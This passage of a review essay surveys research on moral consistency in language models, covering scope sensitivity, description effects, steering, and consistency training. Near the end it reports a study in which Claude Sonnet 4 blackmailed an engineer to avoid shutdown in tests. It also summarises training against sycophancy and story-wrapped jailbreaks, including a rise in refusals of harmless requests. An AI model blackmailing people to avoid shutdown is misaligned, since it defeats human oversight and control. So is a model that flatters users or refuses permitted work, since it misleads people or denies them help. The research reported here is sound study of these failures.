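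Asking for reasoning didn't fix this, but asking all the questions in one conversation did. Marks and Vollberg later found a similar difference for sums of money. The question didn't say what a solution costs, which also affects the right budget, but that can hardly explain why losing a day a week led to the same spending as losing the whole week.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave models up to 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to save the larger group, while Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller one. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had sacrificed the larger group, it often answered "Because this will result in the death of fewer people". It gave the same reason when the groups were equal in size.

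PaLM 2 therefore seems to have endorsed saving more people but miscounted them. Its choices alone would have suggested that it valued large groups less, so a test of scope sensitivity should also ask the model how many people each option saves.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 almost always value saving more lives above saving fewer. Zhou and Ackerman compared the number saved with the fitted utility for people of the same religion or country and for animals of the same species, and found an average rank correlation of 0.9998 across seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. That rules out the compassion fade seen in some donation experiments, at least for these choices. The correlation doesn't measure how much utility rises with each additional life, because it would be 1 whether utility rose in proportion to the number of lives, its square root or its logarithm.

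The ratio between Christians and atheists also seems to differ in newer models. DeepSeek V3.2 assigned a utility of −2.57 to saving one Christian and −2.61 to saving one atheist, and its utility for saving 1,000 Christians was the highest of any religious group. The values for one and 1,000 Christians give a logarithmic slope of about 0.73, so the gap of 0.04 makes one Christian life worth about 1.06 atheist lives.

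Other models still show large ratios between groups. In an informal rerun with a method similar to the original, GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people only about a twentieth as much. Grok 4 Fast valued all groups almost equally. The critic's objection to the original question may also apply to these results.

The utilities fitted to a model's choices depend on the task it is doing as well as the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models ranked 50 outcomes similarly across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the ratio between two outcomes' utilities was typically 2.47 times as large in the task where it was highest as in the task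 where it was lowest.

For human lives compared with large sums of money, the factor was about 1.9. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double between tasks. That follows only if utility is proportional to money. If utility is logarithmic in money, the change in dollars could be far larger. Their outcomes about human life involve preventing one death or adding one year of life in different regions, so they don't show whether the slope over numbers of lives also depends on the task.

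It is also uncertain whether these utilities affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people, if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Other models then judged the texts without knowing the stakes. Texts written for a highly valued outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons with texts written for a less valued one (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A direct instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models could write better when prompted. This is good evidence against treating the utilities as motives, but weaker evidence about verdicts, because a translator who cares about numbers of lives might still translate every text as well as possible.

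Larger models come closer to human choices in the car dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations and found that the distance from human preferences is proportional to model size to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large would therefore be about 21% closer, since 10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79. But people often respond weakly to the number of lives at stake, so a model that is closer to human preferences doesn't necessarily value those numbers correctly.

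### Counts and rates

None of these experiments tests whether models treat counts and rates alike, and no other study of 2026 models seems to have done so for lives. A simple test could use a village of 100 people and a town of 1,000, where everyone will die without help and there is enough money for only one programme:

| Description | Village programme | Town programme |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Saves 90 of the 100 people | Saves 100 of the 1,000 people |
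| Rates | Saves 90% of the 100 people | Saves 10% of the 1,000 people |

Both rows contain the same facts, so a model that switches between the town and the village fails description invariance. A model should choose the town each time if it decides by the number of lives, or the village if it decides by the proportion.

A logarithmic curve would make switching more likely if the model applied it to whichever figure was most prominent. The counts favour the town by only *a* ln(100/90) ≈ 0.11*a*, while the percentages favour the village by *a* ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2*a*. Asking the model afterwards how many people each programme saves would show whether it had misread the percentages or understood them and still preferred the village.

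## Experiments that look inside models or change their sensitivity

A model's answers alone can show that a description changed its verdict, but not what inside the model caused the change. Some researchers therefore record a model's internal activity while it processes a moral question, or alter that activity and check whether the verdict changes. Their experiments mostly compare dilemmas with policy questions, or vivid wording with plain wording, rather than named victims with matched statistics. The interventions can make a model respond less to vivid suffering, but the best-documented one changes verdicts on plain descriptions about as much as on vivid ones.

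### Ethics-related activity in Llama 3.1 8B

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing thousands of simple units called neurons. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons responded unusually strongly to 54 moral prompts. Their tool, from the research organisation Transluce, gives each neuron an AI-written description of the text it responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "fairness" or "harm", then ranked all neurons by the strength of their response.

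Ethics-related neurons made up about 5% of the list for every type of prompt, but their positions varied widely:

| Prompt | Rank of the first ethics-related neuron |
|---|---|
| Steal a drug to save one's wife | 3 |
| Divert a trolley | 4 |
| Choose who must leave a lifeboat | 5 |
| Set taxes for the wealthy | 42 |
| Set the government's role in healthcare | 43 |
| Rank five moral values by importance | 78 |

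The last prompt is full of moral vocabulary, while the trolley prompts contain almost none. Dasdan and colleagues therefore conjecture that ethics-related neurons rank higher when a prompt poses a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people, and that moral vocabulary does not have this effect. They also list exceptions. For a question about the role of the United States in the world, which puts no identifiable person at risk, an ethics-related neuron ranked second. For a scenario about implanting false memories in a dying child, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was 37th.

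The study is presented as exploratory, for good reasons. The prompts differ in topic, length and task as well as concreteness, and the analysis uses only one response to each. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron came fourth for one trolley prompt and second for another that was almost identical, so small differences in rank mean little. There were no non-moral prompts for comparison. The recordings also combine activity from the prompt with activity from the model's answer, so a high rank may reflect moral language in the answer. The word list includes "harm" and "safety", so a neuron that responds to any accident could count as ethics-related, which would favour prompts about physical danger.

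The study also relates only loosely to identified victims. The people are anonymous in 15 of the trolley prompts, and in 16 they have an attribute such as a religion or a family tie to the reader. The audit detected no difference between the two sets in how high ethics-related neurons ranked.

Dasdan and colleagues did not alter any neurons, so a high rank also does not show that a neuron affects the verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that altered internal activity in 14 models. Strengthening a signal for the kind of standard at issue made the models 6 to 39 percentage points more likely to complete "is a matter of" with a moral word. When the prompt asked for an evaluation, strengthening the same signal lowered the models' evaluations of both moral and non-moral items. Activity that marks a topic as moral can therefore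 differ from activity that determines a moral judgment.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

If vivid descriptions change verdicts through something like sympathy, a model should have internal signals that correspond to emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such signals in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result for each emotion is a *vector*, a list of numbers they could compare with the model's activity on new text.

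The vectors respond to what a prompt implies as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The signal for "terrified" in the later layers was higher when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the prompts differed by only one digit.

The emotion vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

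These experiments concern a user's own situation and the model's preferences between activities. They don't compare a named victim with a statistic, so they can't show that emotion concepts cause a description shift. To help test this with the same method, a researcher could measure the "sad" signal after the names of the twelve people killed by the factory and after the matched death rate, then suppress any difference and see whether the verdicts still differ. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these signals do not imply that the model feels anything.

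### Steering step by step

*Activation steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity while it runs. Sauter and Schirmer used it to control how strongly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responded to the vivid suffering in their dilemmas. The method has three steps:

1. **Record the difference.** The model reads the plain and emotional versions of 106 dilemmas. For each dilemma, the researchers take the activity in a middle layer at the end of the prompt, and subtract the plain version from the emotional one.
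2. **Average the differences.** Each dilemma counts in proportion to how much the emotional version raised the probability of breaking the rule. Dilemmas in which it did not raise the probability count for nothing.
3. **Add the average to new text.** While the model reads another dilemma, the researchers add the average difference, multiplied by a strength α, to the activity in that layer. They then rescale the result so that its overall size stays the same.

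A positive α should make the model more sensitive to vivid suffering, and a negative α should make it less sensitive. The differences from separate dilemmas pointed in only loosely similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.20 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The averaged vector therefore represents something the dilemmas have in common, but most of the change in each dilemma was specific to that dilemma.

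On 32 new dilemmas, each unit of α raised the probability of breaking the rule after the emotional version by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 3.0). A straight line through the results puts the shift without steering at 2.4 points, so a strength of about −0.9 would cancel it:

2.4 + 2.6 × (−0.9) ≈ 0

At α = −5, the line gives a shift of about −11 points, so the model would be less willing to break the rule after reading about vivid suffering than after reading the plain version. At α = 5, the shift would be about 15 points. For the emotional versions, the strongest steering in each direction had more effect than prompting the model to keep its distance from the emotions or to give them weight.

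But these figures compare a steered answer to the emotional version with an unsteered answer to the plain one. When Sauter and Schirmer steered the plain versions, each unit of α raised the probability of breaking the rule by 2.8 points, almost the same as for the emotional versions. A strength of −5 would therefore lower the probability by about 13 points for the emotional version and 14 for the plain one, so the gap between them would hardly change. Steering every text makes the model more or less willing to break rules overall. To remove the shift, someone would have to steer only the vivid texts, which requires deciding beforehand which texts are vivid and how vivid they are.

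This may result from how the researchers built the vector. In every emotional version, breaking the rule relieves the suffering, and the averaging gives more weight to dilemmas where vividness led to more rule-breaking. The vector could therefore represent rule-breaking as much as vividness. Dilemmas in which vivid suffering is a reason to keep the rule would help separate the two. If a negative α made the model more willing to break the rule in these dilemmas, it would be reducing the weight of the suffering, whereas if it made the model less willing, it would be promoting obedience to rules.

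### What else steering changes

Sauter and Schirmer report that steering costs only 1 to 3 percentage points on general tests. With the emotional vector at α = −5, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 68.8% to 65.8%. Average accuracy on ETHICS, a collection of five tests of moral judgment, fell from 65.5% to 62.8%. The average conceals much larger changes on individual tests:

| ETHICS test | α = −5 | No steering | α = 5 |
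|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 58.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Utilitarianism | 68.9% | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| Virtue | 86.6% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| Deontology | 49.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Justice | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

Accuracy on the last two tests was the same at every strength and close to chance, perhaps because the model gave the same answer to every question. Including these tests in the average makes the side effects look smaller.

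Reducing the model's response to vivid suffering lowered its accuracy by 12 points on the commonsense morality test, in which it judges whether ordinary acts are wrong. That is a serious loss for a change meant to make moral verdicts more reliable. The model may have become less concerned about harm, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether it excused more wrongs or condemned more innocent acts. Increasing the response lowered accuracy by about 9 points on the utilitarianism and virtue tests, so neither change is a general improvement.

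Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, give a reason to be cautious about calling a model more Kantian when it has been steered towards following rules, or more utilitarian when it has been steered towards breaking them. They worked with three models, including the one that Sauter and Schirmer steered, and took some of their dilemmas from the same collection. For each theory, they built a vector from the difference between the model's activity under an instruction to apply that theory and under a neutral instruction. Another model then scored how far each answer applied Kantian and utilitarian reasoning.

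A written instruction to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors changed both scores in the same way and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical theory, and only 5% to 8% of its squared length distinguished Kantian from utilitarian reasoning. When Xu and Sun isolated and strengthened that distinguishing part, they recovered between a quarter and two-fifths of the instruction's effect without making the answers much less coherent or accurate.

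Xu and Sun's vectors come from instructions, while Sauter and Schirmer's come from changes to the dilemmas, so the result for one may not hold exactly for the other. Xu and Sun also scored the models' reasoning rather than their verdicts. Even so, a change in the rate of rule-breaking does not show that a model has adopted a theory. Steering can also affect views outside the intended topic. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that vectors for basic moral values, such as care and loyalty, shifted models' answers about political ideology.

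### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Adding the same vector to two texts leaves the difference between them unchanged, at least in the layer where it is added. Suppose two numbers describe the model's activity, and the second represents vividness. The plain text gives (3, 1) and the vivid one gives (3, 5). Subtracting 4 from the second number gives (3, −3) and (3, 1), which are as far apart as before. Setting the second number to zero instead gives (3, 0) for both. This operation, called *projection*, can in principle remove a description shift without anyone labelling the texts.

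Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, used projection as part of a method called VALIGN. They tested it on 24,070 two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. An AI model rewrote each case in three ways meant to keep the facts fixed. One rewrite emphasised particular values, another changed whether the options stressed short-term or long-term consequences, and a third made one option more vivid. The rewrites favoured the option the model being tested had originally rejected.

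The rewrites do not always preserve the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits that the post is harmful. The vivid version of "censor the post" is "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds that the censorship works. An AI check rated the rewrites highly for preserving facts, but some changes of verdict may be reasonable responses to the changed facts.

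Rewrites that emphasised values changed 36% to 47% of verdicts, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. Vivid rewrites changed no more verdicts than paraphrases did:

| Model | Paraphrase | Vivid rewrite | Vivid rewrite with VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.3% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0% | 14.0% | 11.3% |

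Vividness may still have had a small effect. Hwang and colleagues separately counted flips in which the probability of an option changed by at least 15 percentage points. These were somewhat more common after vivid rewrites than after paraphrases, at 13.2% versus 10.1% for Qwen and 8.2% versus 6.1% for Mistral. For Llama, the paper gives two conflicting figures for vivid rewrites, 9.2% and 3.8%, versus 1.0% for paraphrases.

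To see how framing affected the models internally, Hwang and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which converts the activity in each layer into the words the model would predict if processing stopped there. When the verdict flipped, the balance between the two options diverged mainly in the middle to final layers. Rewrites about timing brought up words such as "immediate", while vivid ones brought up "tie" and "tied" in Llama and "escape" and "silent" in Mistral. The researchers interpret "tie" as a sign of ambivalence, but a few words are weak evidence for that. The late divergence is unsurprising because a flipped verdict has to appear in the final layer, which produces the model's answer.

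VALIGN combines three changes. The researchers prompt the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and "let your core values guide your judgment". They also ask the model what values it uses to make decisions, and add a vector taken from its activity on that question. Finally, they find the four main directions in which vivid and time-related rewrites change the model's activity, and project them out.

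VALIGN reduced flips after vivid rewrites by 2 to 4 percentage points. It reduced flips more across all three kinds of rewrite, from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. However, large flips after vivid rewrites rose to 10.7% in Llama, higher than either figure without VALIGN.

The vector for the model's own values did not reduce how often Llama's verdicts flipped after vivid rewrites. The flip rate was 13.4% with the full method and 13.2% without the vector. Leaving out either the prompt or the projection raised the rate above 30%, which is higher than with no intervention. The benefit therefore seems to depend on using the prompt and the projection together.

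Hwang and colleagues also report that telling models to evaluate the options objectively made them more sensitive to framing. With that instruction, vivid rewrites flipped 46% to 54% of verdicts. But random choices between two options would flip about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general.

VALIGN comes closer to removing a shift than adding a vector does, but a lower flip rate doesn't establish that the remaining verdicts are good. The directions it projects out might carry information about how badly people are suffering, so removing them could lower the model's concern after both descriptions. VALIGN doesn't instruct the model to follow any moral theory, and flip rates can't show whether its verdicts moved towards one. Applying VALIGN to the paraphrases as well would show whether it targets framing or just makes all answers steadier.

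### Stories and plain statements in training documents

Developers could also try to change a model's sensitivity through the documents they train it on. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, studied how the style of such documents affects a model's reasoning about animal welfare. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features of style. The passages in a pair covered the same topic but differed in one feature, such as whether they used moral vocabulary. The researchers trained copies of two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on either 100 passages with a feature or 100 without it.

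They then tested each copy on 50 questions with two prepared answers, one favouring animal welfare and one acknowledging the concern but reaching another conclusion. The score is the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. Before this training, the Llama model scored 0.774 and the Mistral model 0.594, and both preferred the pro-animal answer to 48 of the 50 questions. The table gives the score after training with a feature minus the score after training without it:

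| Feature of the training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Told as a story | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged claims | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that writers who want to influence models should assert a position, not merely describe a scene. Their results on stories don't fit this advice very well. In one pair of passages, the story describes a crew member opening a vent, looking inside and spotting a trapped animal, while the plain statement is that the vent is open and an animal is present. Neither passage takes a moral position, yet training on stories produced higher scores than training on plain statements.

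The result for sensory detail also does not show that descriptions of suffering reduce concern. In the example pair, the concrete passage describes the cold steel of the vent and the sound of claws scraping against the duct, while the abstract one says that the crew member "perceived the animal's movement". Most of the added detail is about the vent. Passages that described severe injuries produced higher scores than passages about mild harm, although the animal also suffers more in those passages.

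Many of the differences between the Llama copies reflect how much concern they lost. The copies trained on concrete and abstract passages scored 0.679 and 0.742, both below the original 0.774. Training on stories also left Llama below its original score, though further above the copies trained on plain statements. In Mistral, training on stories raised the score slightly, from 0.594 to 0.627.

The effects of style are also less certain than the small p-values suggest. Brazilek and Dunn trained each version five times with different random seeds, but used the same 100 passages each time. The repeats show that the results do not depend much on chance during training, but they do not test whether another set of passages would have the same effects.

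The study measures a model's overall stance on animal welfare, so it can't show whether any of the training changes a description shift. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on stories about individual animals and another on totals describing the same harms, then test both on new matched pairs. Training on stories might increase the model's concern for animals however a text describes them, or only when the text describes them individually. A single score for concern about animals could rise by the same amount in both cases.

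## Which kind of consistency training should aim for

Developers can train a model to react less strongly to a description, but they first have to decide which reactions are mistakes. They could aim for a model that gives matched descriptions the same verdict, responds properly to the number of people affected, follows its own stated principles, or shifts its verdicts as much as people do. They could also aim for one that gives different verdicts only when it can name a relevant difference between the cases. This last target is the easiest to defend, because it requires the same verdict on truly matched pairs and leaves room for disagreement about everything else. But a model can easily fake it, so developers also need to check the model against the other targets.

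### The same verdict for matched descriptions

Developers can train and test models for description invariance without knowing the right verdict. Someone who wants to close the factory and someone who wants to keep it open can agree that the victims' names shouldn't decide the matter. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard (such as crowd workers' answers), 28 measured consistency, and only 10 checked whether verdicts were reasonable, meaning within acceptable limits. They argue for relying less on reference answers and more on consistency and reasonableness, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions.

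However, a model can be invariant because it gives equally little weight to everyone's welfare. If its verdict is always to keep the factory open, however the case is described, its description shift is zero. Defenders of invariance can reply that no single property guarantees good verdicts, and that a model which gives people's welfare too little weight needs other training as well. That reply is fair if the developer also checks whether the verdicts got worse as the shift shrank. In the first Rokia experiment, teaching people about the bias made them more consistent mainly by making them less generous.

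De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that one kind of consistency can improve while other aspects of moral judgment do not. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better about dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the answers it judged to be better argued. They then tested it on other material:

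| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was much less sensitive to the order of the options, but just as likely as before to agree with both people in a quarrel when each told their own side. The rise in accepted framings is less certain than the other figures, because the model scored its own answers on that measure. Scores from a larger model also showed a rise, although the two sets of scores often differed on individual answers.

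De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise, the one in the prompt. They have not tested this, though a comparison without any training also suggests it. With four example answers in the original model's prompt, order changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, but it accepted the user's framing 29% of the time.

### Responding to the number of people

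Testing for scope sensitivity detects a model that gives everyone's welfare equally little weight, because such a model would not close the factory even if it killed 1,200 people. Almost every moral theory implies that 1,200 deaths are a stronger reason to act than 12.

Theories disagree much more about how much stronger the response should be, so training a model to respond by a precise amount can commit it to one theory. Suppose a developer rewards the model for multiplying the number of people by the harm to each. If a cough counts as a millionth of a death, this formula implies that the model should let one person die to spare two million people a cough. Many philosophers, and most people, would reject that. The formula would also make the model treat one certain death the same as a thousand people each facing a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Frick and Stefánsson dispute that the two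 should be treated alike.

A developer can avoid most of this by training only on comparisons in which one option saves more people and the harm, cost and certainty are the same. Saving 1,000 strangers instead of 100 for the same price conflicts with Taurek's view but with few others. The developer could accept a range for how much more the model would spend to save the larger group. A model that values lives equally would spend ten times as much to save 1,000 people as to save 100, while one with the logarithmic curve U(N) = ln N would spend only 1.5 times as much. A range from five to ten times would exclude that degree of numbing without requiring exact proportionality.

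### Agreement with stated principles

If a model states its rule and follows it, a regulator can predict its verdicts and object to the rule before anyone is hurt. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu) calls the match between a model's beliefs and choices "coherence", and warns that a model without it could pursue goals its users can't see.

But a model's verdicts can match its principles even when the principles are bad. For example, it might state that deaths in poor towns count half as much as deaths elsewhere, and give verdicts about closing factories that follow this principle. A principle like "do what is best overall" can also be so vague that any verdict fits it.

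One reply is that a bad principle is easier to spot and correct when the model states it than when it has to be inferred from thousands of verdicts. This reply holds only for principles precise enough to settle a case.

### Matching people's sensitivity

Human reactions may reflect moral knowledge that no theory has captured, and people may find it easier to trust a model that reacts as they do. Both are reasons to take notice when a model's verdict differs from almost everyone's.

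They are weaker reasons to copy every shift that people show. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting moral judgments with predicting how people answer mathematics questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers larger. Similarly, a model that matched people's donations in the online replication would offer about the same for one child as for eight.

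Later replications have mostly failed to reproduce the original effects in people, so it is also unclear which human result models should match. Models differ in how closely they match people, too. Hubbard and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate how hard various choices were. People find it harder to choose between two sacred values, such as workers' safety and the environment, than between two ordinary ones, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. GPT-4o showed this pattern in 13 of 15 runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one of 15. It isn't obvious that this makes GPT-4o's moral judgment better.

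A more promising version of this target would match the verdicts people reach after considering both descriptions. But Struchiner and colleagues found no single pattern when people considered both forms of a legal question. So human data can help a developer notice odd verdicts or predict how donors will respond, but they don't provide a clear training target.

### Differences the model can justify

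People usually argue about consistency by asking for a relevant difference between cases. If a regulator closes one factory and not another, the owner of the closed factory will ask how the two differ. A developer can hold a model to the same standard without deciding every disputed question in advance. The model may put the trapped miner first if its answer gives the reason that the miner faces certain death and the others a small risk each. When two texts agree on every relevant fact, there is no such difference, so the verdict should be the same.

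The danger is that the model makes up a difference afterwards to justify its verdicts, and current models can think of many differences to cite. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, a task that philosophers had already done. The lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a comparison of 11 models on 100 cases, points that only the models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar reasonably take this as evidence of skill in moral reasoning, but it also means that a model can nearly always find some difference between two texts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that rewarding good arguments could produce "persuasive rationalizations for a predetermined verdict".

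A model that knows many considerations may also fail to pick out the ones that matter. Kilov and colleagues had people compare six models' analyses of published dilemmas with the best of several answers from non-experts, and the models did as well or better on every measure. But in new scenarios with irrelevant details mixed in, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant features. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

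The best way to catch invented differences is to test each explanation on a new case, as with the liver for Anna or Ben. Suppose a model's explanation for closing the factory only after reading the names is that they are better evidence of what caused the deaths. The tester can add to both texts that doctors have confirmed the cause in every case. If the explanation is true, the verdicts should then match.

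Passing this check shows that the stated difference affects the verdict, but not that it is morally relevant. A model could openly and consistently favour victims whose names are common in its own country. Someone still has to judge whether its reasons are good. Zhu and Lazar cite a related argument by Haas and colleagues, also from 2026, that acceptable answers on existing tests don't establish the moral competence needed to justify greater trust. Explanations that correctly predict verdicts in new cases would be better evidence, because a model can't produce them by recalling a familiar answer.

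### How consistency training works

Developers already use a form of consistency training against other problems. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to models that agree with a user's wrong opinion, or that answer a harmful request once the user wraps it in a story. The usual method has three steps:

1. **Answer the clean prompt.** The model answers a question without the misleading addition, such as "What is 2 + 2?"
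2. **Add the cue.** The researchers add something that should make no difference, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.
3. **Imitate the clean answer.** They train the model to give its original answer to the new prompt.

Another version trains the model to reduce the squared distance between its internal activations at the end of the altered prompt and the original model's activations at the end of the clean one.

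Training a model to imitate answers and training it on internal activity reduced agreement with wrong opinions about equally well. Imitating answers was much better at stopping disguised harmful requests. On one test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut their success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Across two tests of such harmless requests, the model answered 75.5% after learning to imitate answers and 88.3% after training on internal activity.

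*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four methods on five models. Its main measure of sycophancy is the probability that a model chooses an answer when the prompt pushes it towards that answer, minus the probability without the push. This measure has the same form as the description shift.

Moral descriptions raise a problem that a user's wrong opinion does not, because neither text is the clean one. The factory model closes the factory with probability 0.80 after the names and 0.62 after the rate. A developer could remove the shift in several ways:

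| Answer to imitate | After names | After rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| The answer to the rate | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| The answer to the names | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The average of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

A developer can't use invariance to choose between the last three rows, because it doesn't show whether the names made the model too concerned or the rate made it not concerned enough. When the vivid text has produced the better verdict, a developer who always treats the drier text as clean would teach the model to care less about deaths in general.

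Rewarding agreement instead of imitating an answer has a different flaw. Suppose the model answers each text once and gets a reward if the answers match. If *p* and *q* are its probabilities of closing the factory after the two texts, the chance of a reward is

P(match) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.62, the chance of a reward is 0.496 + 0.076 = 0.572. If the model removed the shift by moving both probabilities to 0.62, that chance would fall to 0.529. It is highest when the model always closes the factory or never closes it. The reward therefore favours certainty as well as consistency, even where the reasons are evenly balanced. Penalising the squared difference (*p* − *q*)² avoids this, since the penalty is zero whenever the probabilities are equal. They are also equal if the model never closes any factory, so the developer still needs to check how the model responds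 to numbers.

### When the pairs are not matched

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore whatever differs between two prompts, even when the difference is a relevant fact.

Hwang and colleagues measured framing effects in medical triage, where a model decides which patients to treat first. Rewrites that stressed effects "right now" or "months from now" changed 79% of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts, compared with 42% for paraphrases. But how soon a patient needs help is one of the most important facts in triage. If the new wording suggested that one patient needed help sooner, many of the changed verdicts may have been correct. Training the model to give the same answer to both versions could teach it to ignore urgency.

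Treating one certain death and a thousand small risks as a matched pair would train the model to judge by expected deaths alone, even if nobody had decided that it should.

Irpan and colleagues note that their method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, the method can make the model consistently unsafe. To avoid this, they kept only harmful requests whose plain versions the model had refused. Moral questions often have no agreed answer to filter by. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

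To guard against that, a developer could add pairs in which one relevant fact changes. Suppose a triage model treats a patient first in 90% of cases when the patient is bleeding heavily and in 30% when the same patient has a sprained wrist. If consistency training reduces this 60-point gap to 20 points, the training has weakened a distinction the model should make, even if the model's description shift on other pairs is now zero.

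### What developers say they want

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Under the fairness section of the 27 October 2025 version, models should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details, and apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In the section's example, a model grading a student's proof of the Pythagorean theorem should give the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

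OpenAI's rule comes close to description invariance for names. It doesn't settle the harder cases, because people disagree about which details are irrelevant. Frick could accept the rule and still put the trapped miner first by arguing that concentrated risk is relevant context.

OpenAI also tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, and calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy". Steering includes stressing some viewpoints and leaving out others, which matters for the descriptions models write as well as those they read. A model that told a regulator about each of the twelve victims by name, but mentioned the workers only as "300 jobs", could influence the decision without stating a verdict. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to break up with someone, and the model should help them think it through instead of answering yes. A model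 that follows this advice may rarely give the plain verdicts that consistency tests rely on.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document that describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of doing this and provides some of the best evidence on whether training on one kind of moral case improves behaviour in another.

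### How far the training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop models that act on their own from taking unethical shortcuts, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

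Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice worked as well as training on near-copies of the test. It took about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of roughly 85 million, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

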